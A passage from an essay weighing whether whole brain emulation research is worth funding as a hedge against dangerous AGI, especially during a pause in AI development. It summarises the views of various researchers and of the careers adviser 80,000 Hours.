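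Others, including Salamon and the organisers of the Foresight workshops, would fund emulation as a hedge in case designed AI can't be made safe. Eckersley and Sandberg sympathise, because they think emulation would be less disruptive while computers are slow. A hedge may be unlikely to succeed, but it has to work in the cases where the main plan fails. If AGI arrives in the next few years and goes badly, an emulation programme will be nowhere near finished, so the hedge covers the cases where AI development stalls or somebody stops it.

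The argument for emulation during a pause is therefore stronger than the argument for it as a general hedge, though nobody has worked it out in much detail. djbinder considers a pause the most favourable scenario for emulation, but too unlikely to justify a large investment. Someone more confident that governments will stop AI could reasonably fund methods that would take years to develop from nothing, such as faster scanning, and wait until the pause had begun to fund a human scan. They would also need to persuade those governments to let emulation research continue, which would be difficult if officials feared that AI developers might learn from it.

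*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes pursuing either AGI or emulation for now. It argues that emulation research could strengthen AI, although a finished emulation might prevent an AGI from killing everyone. A commenter on the LessWrong version takes a position in between. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that "WBE research" proposed without any details will do harm, but is enthusiastic about some projects to map connections in the brain. Judging projects separately is more useful to a funder than a single verdict on the field, because a scanner, a learning rule and a test for the suffering of emulated mice have very different risks.

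80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has not settled on any of these positions. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on emulation, it once rated the subject a "potential highest priority area", meaning that closer study might show it to be among the world's most important problems. 80,000 Hours now lists emulation as "Sometimes recommended" and suggests that people might do more good by working on one of its top priorities. It isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good overall, but it thinks the work could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. The first condition is at least plausible, but the second is very hard to meet without a pause.

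80,000 Hours is more confident about research into how to govern emulation, such as how to prevent a permanent dictatorship of digital people. That research needs no microscopes and wouldn't help AI companies make their systems more capable. It would still be useful if AGI came first and made emulation possible a year or two later. 80,000 Hours would also like someone to study whether people should be working on emulation at all, and knew of nobody doing that full time when it wrote its profile. Paying one researcher to do so would cost far less than producing a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse brain.
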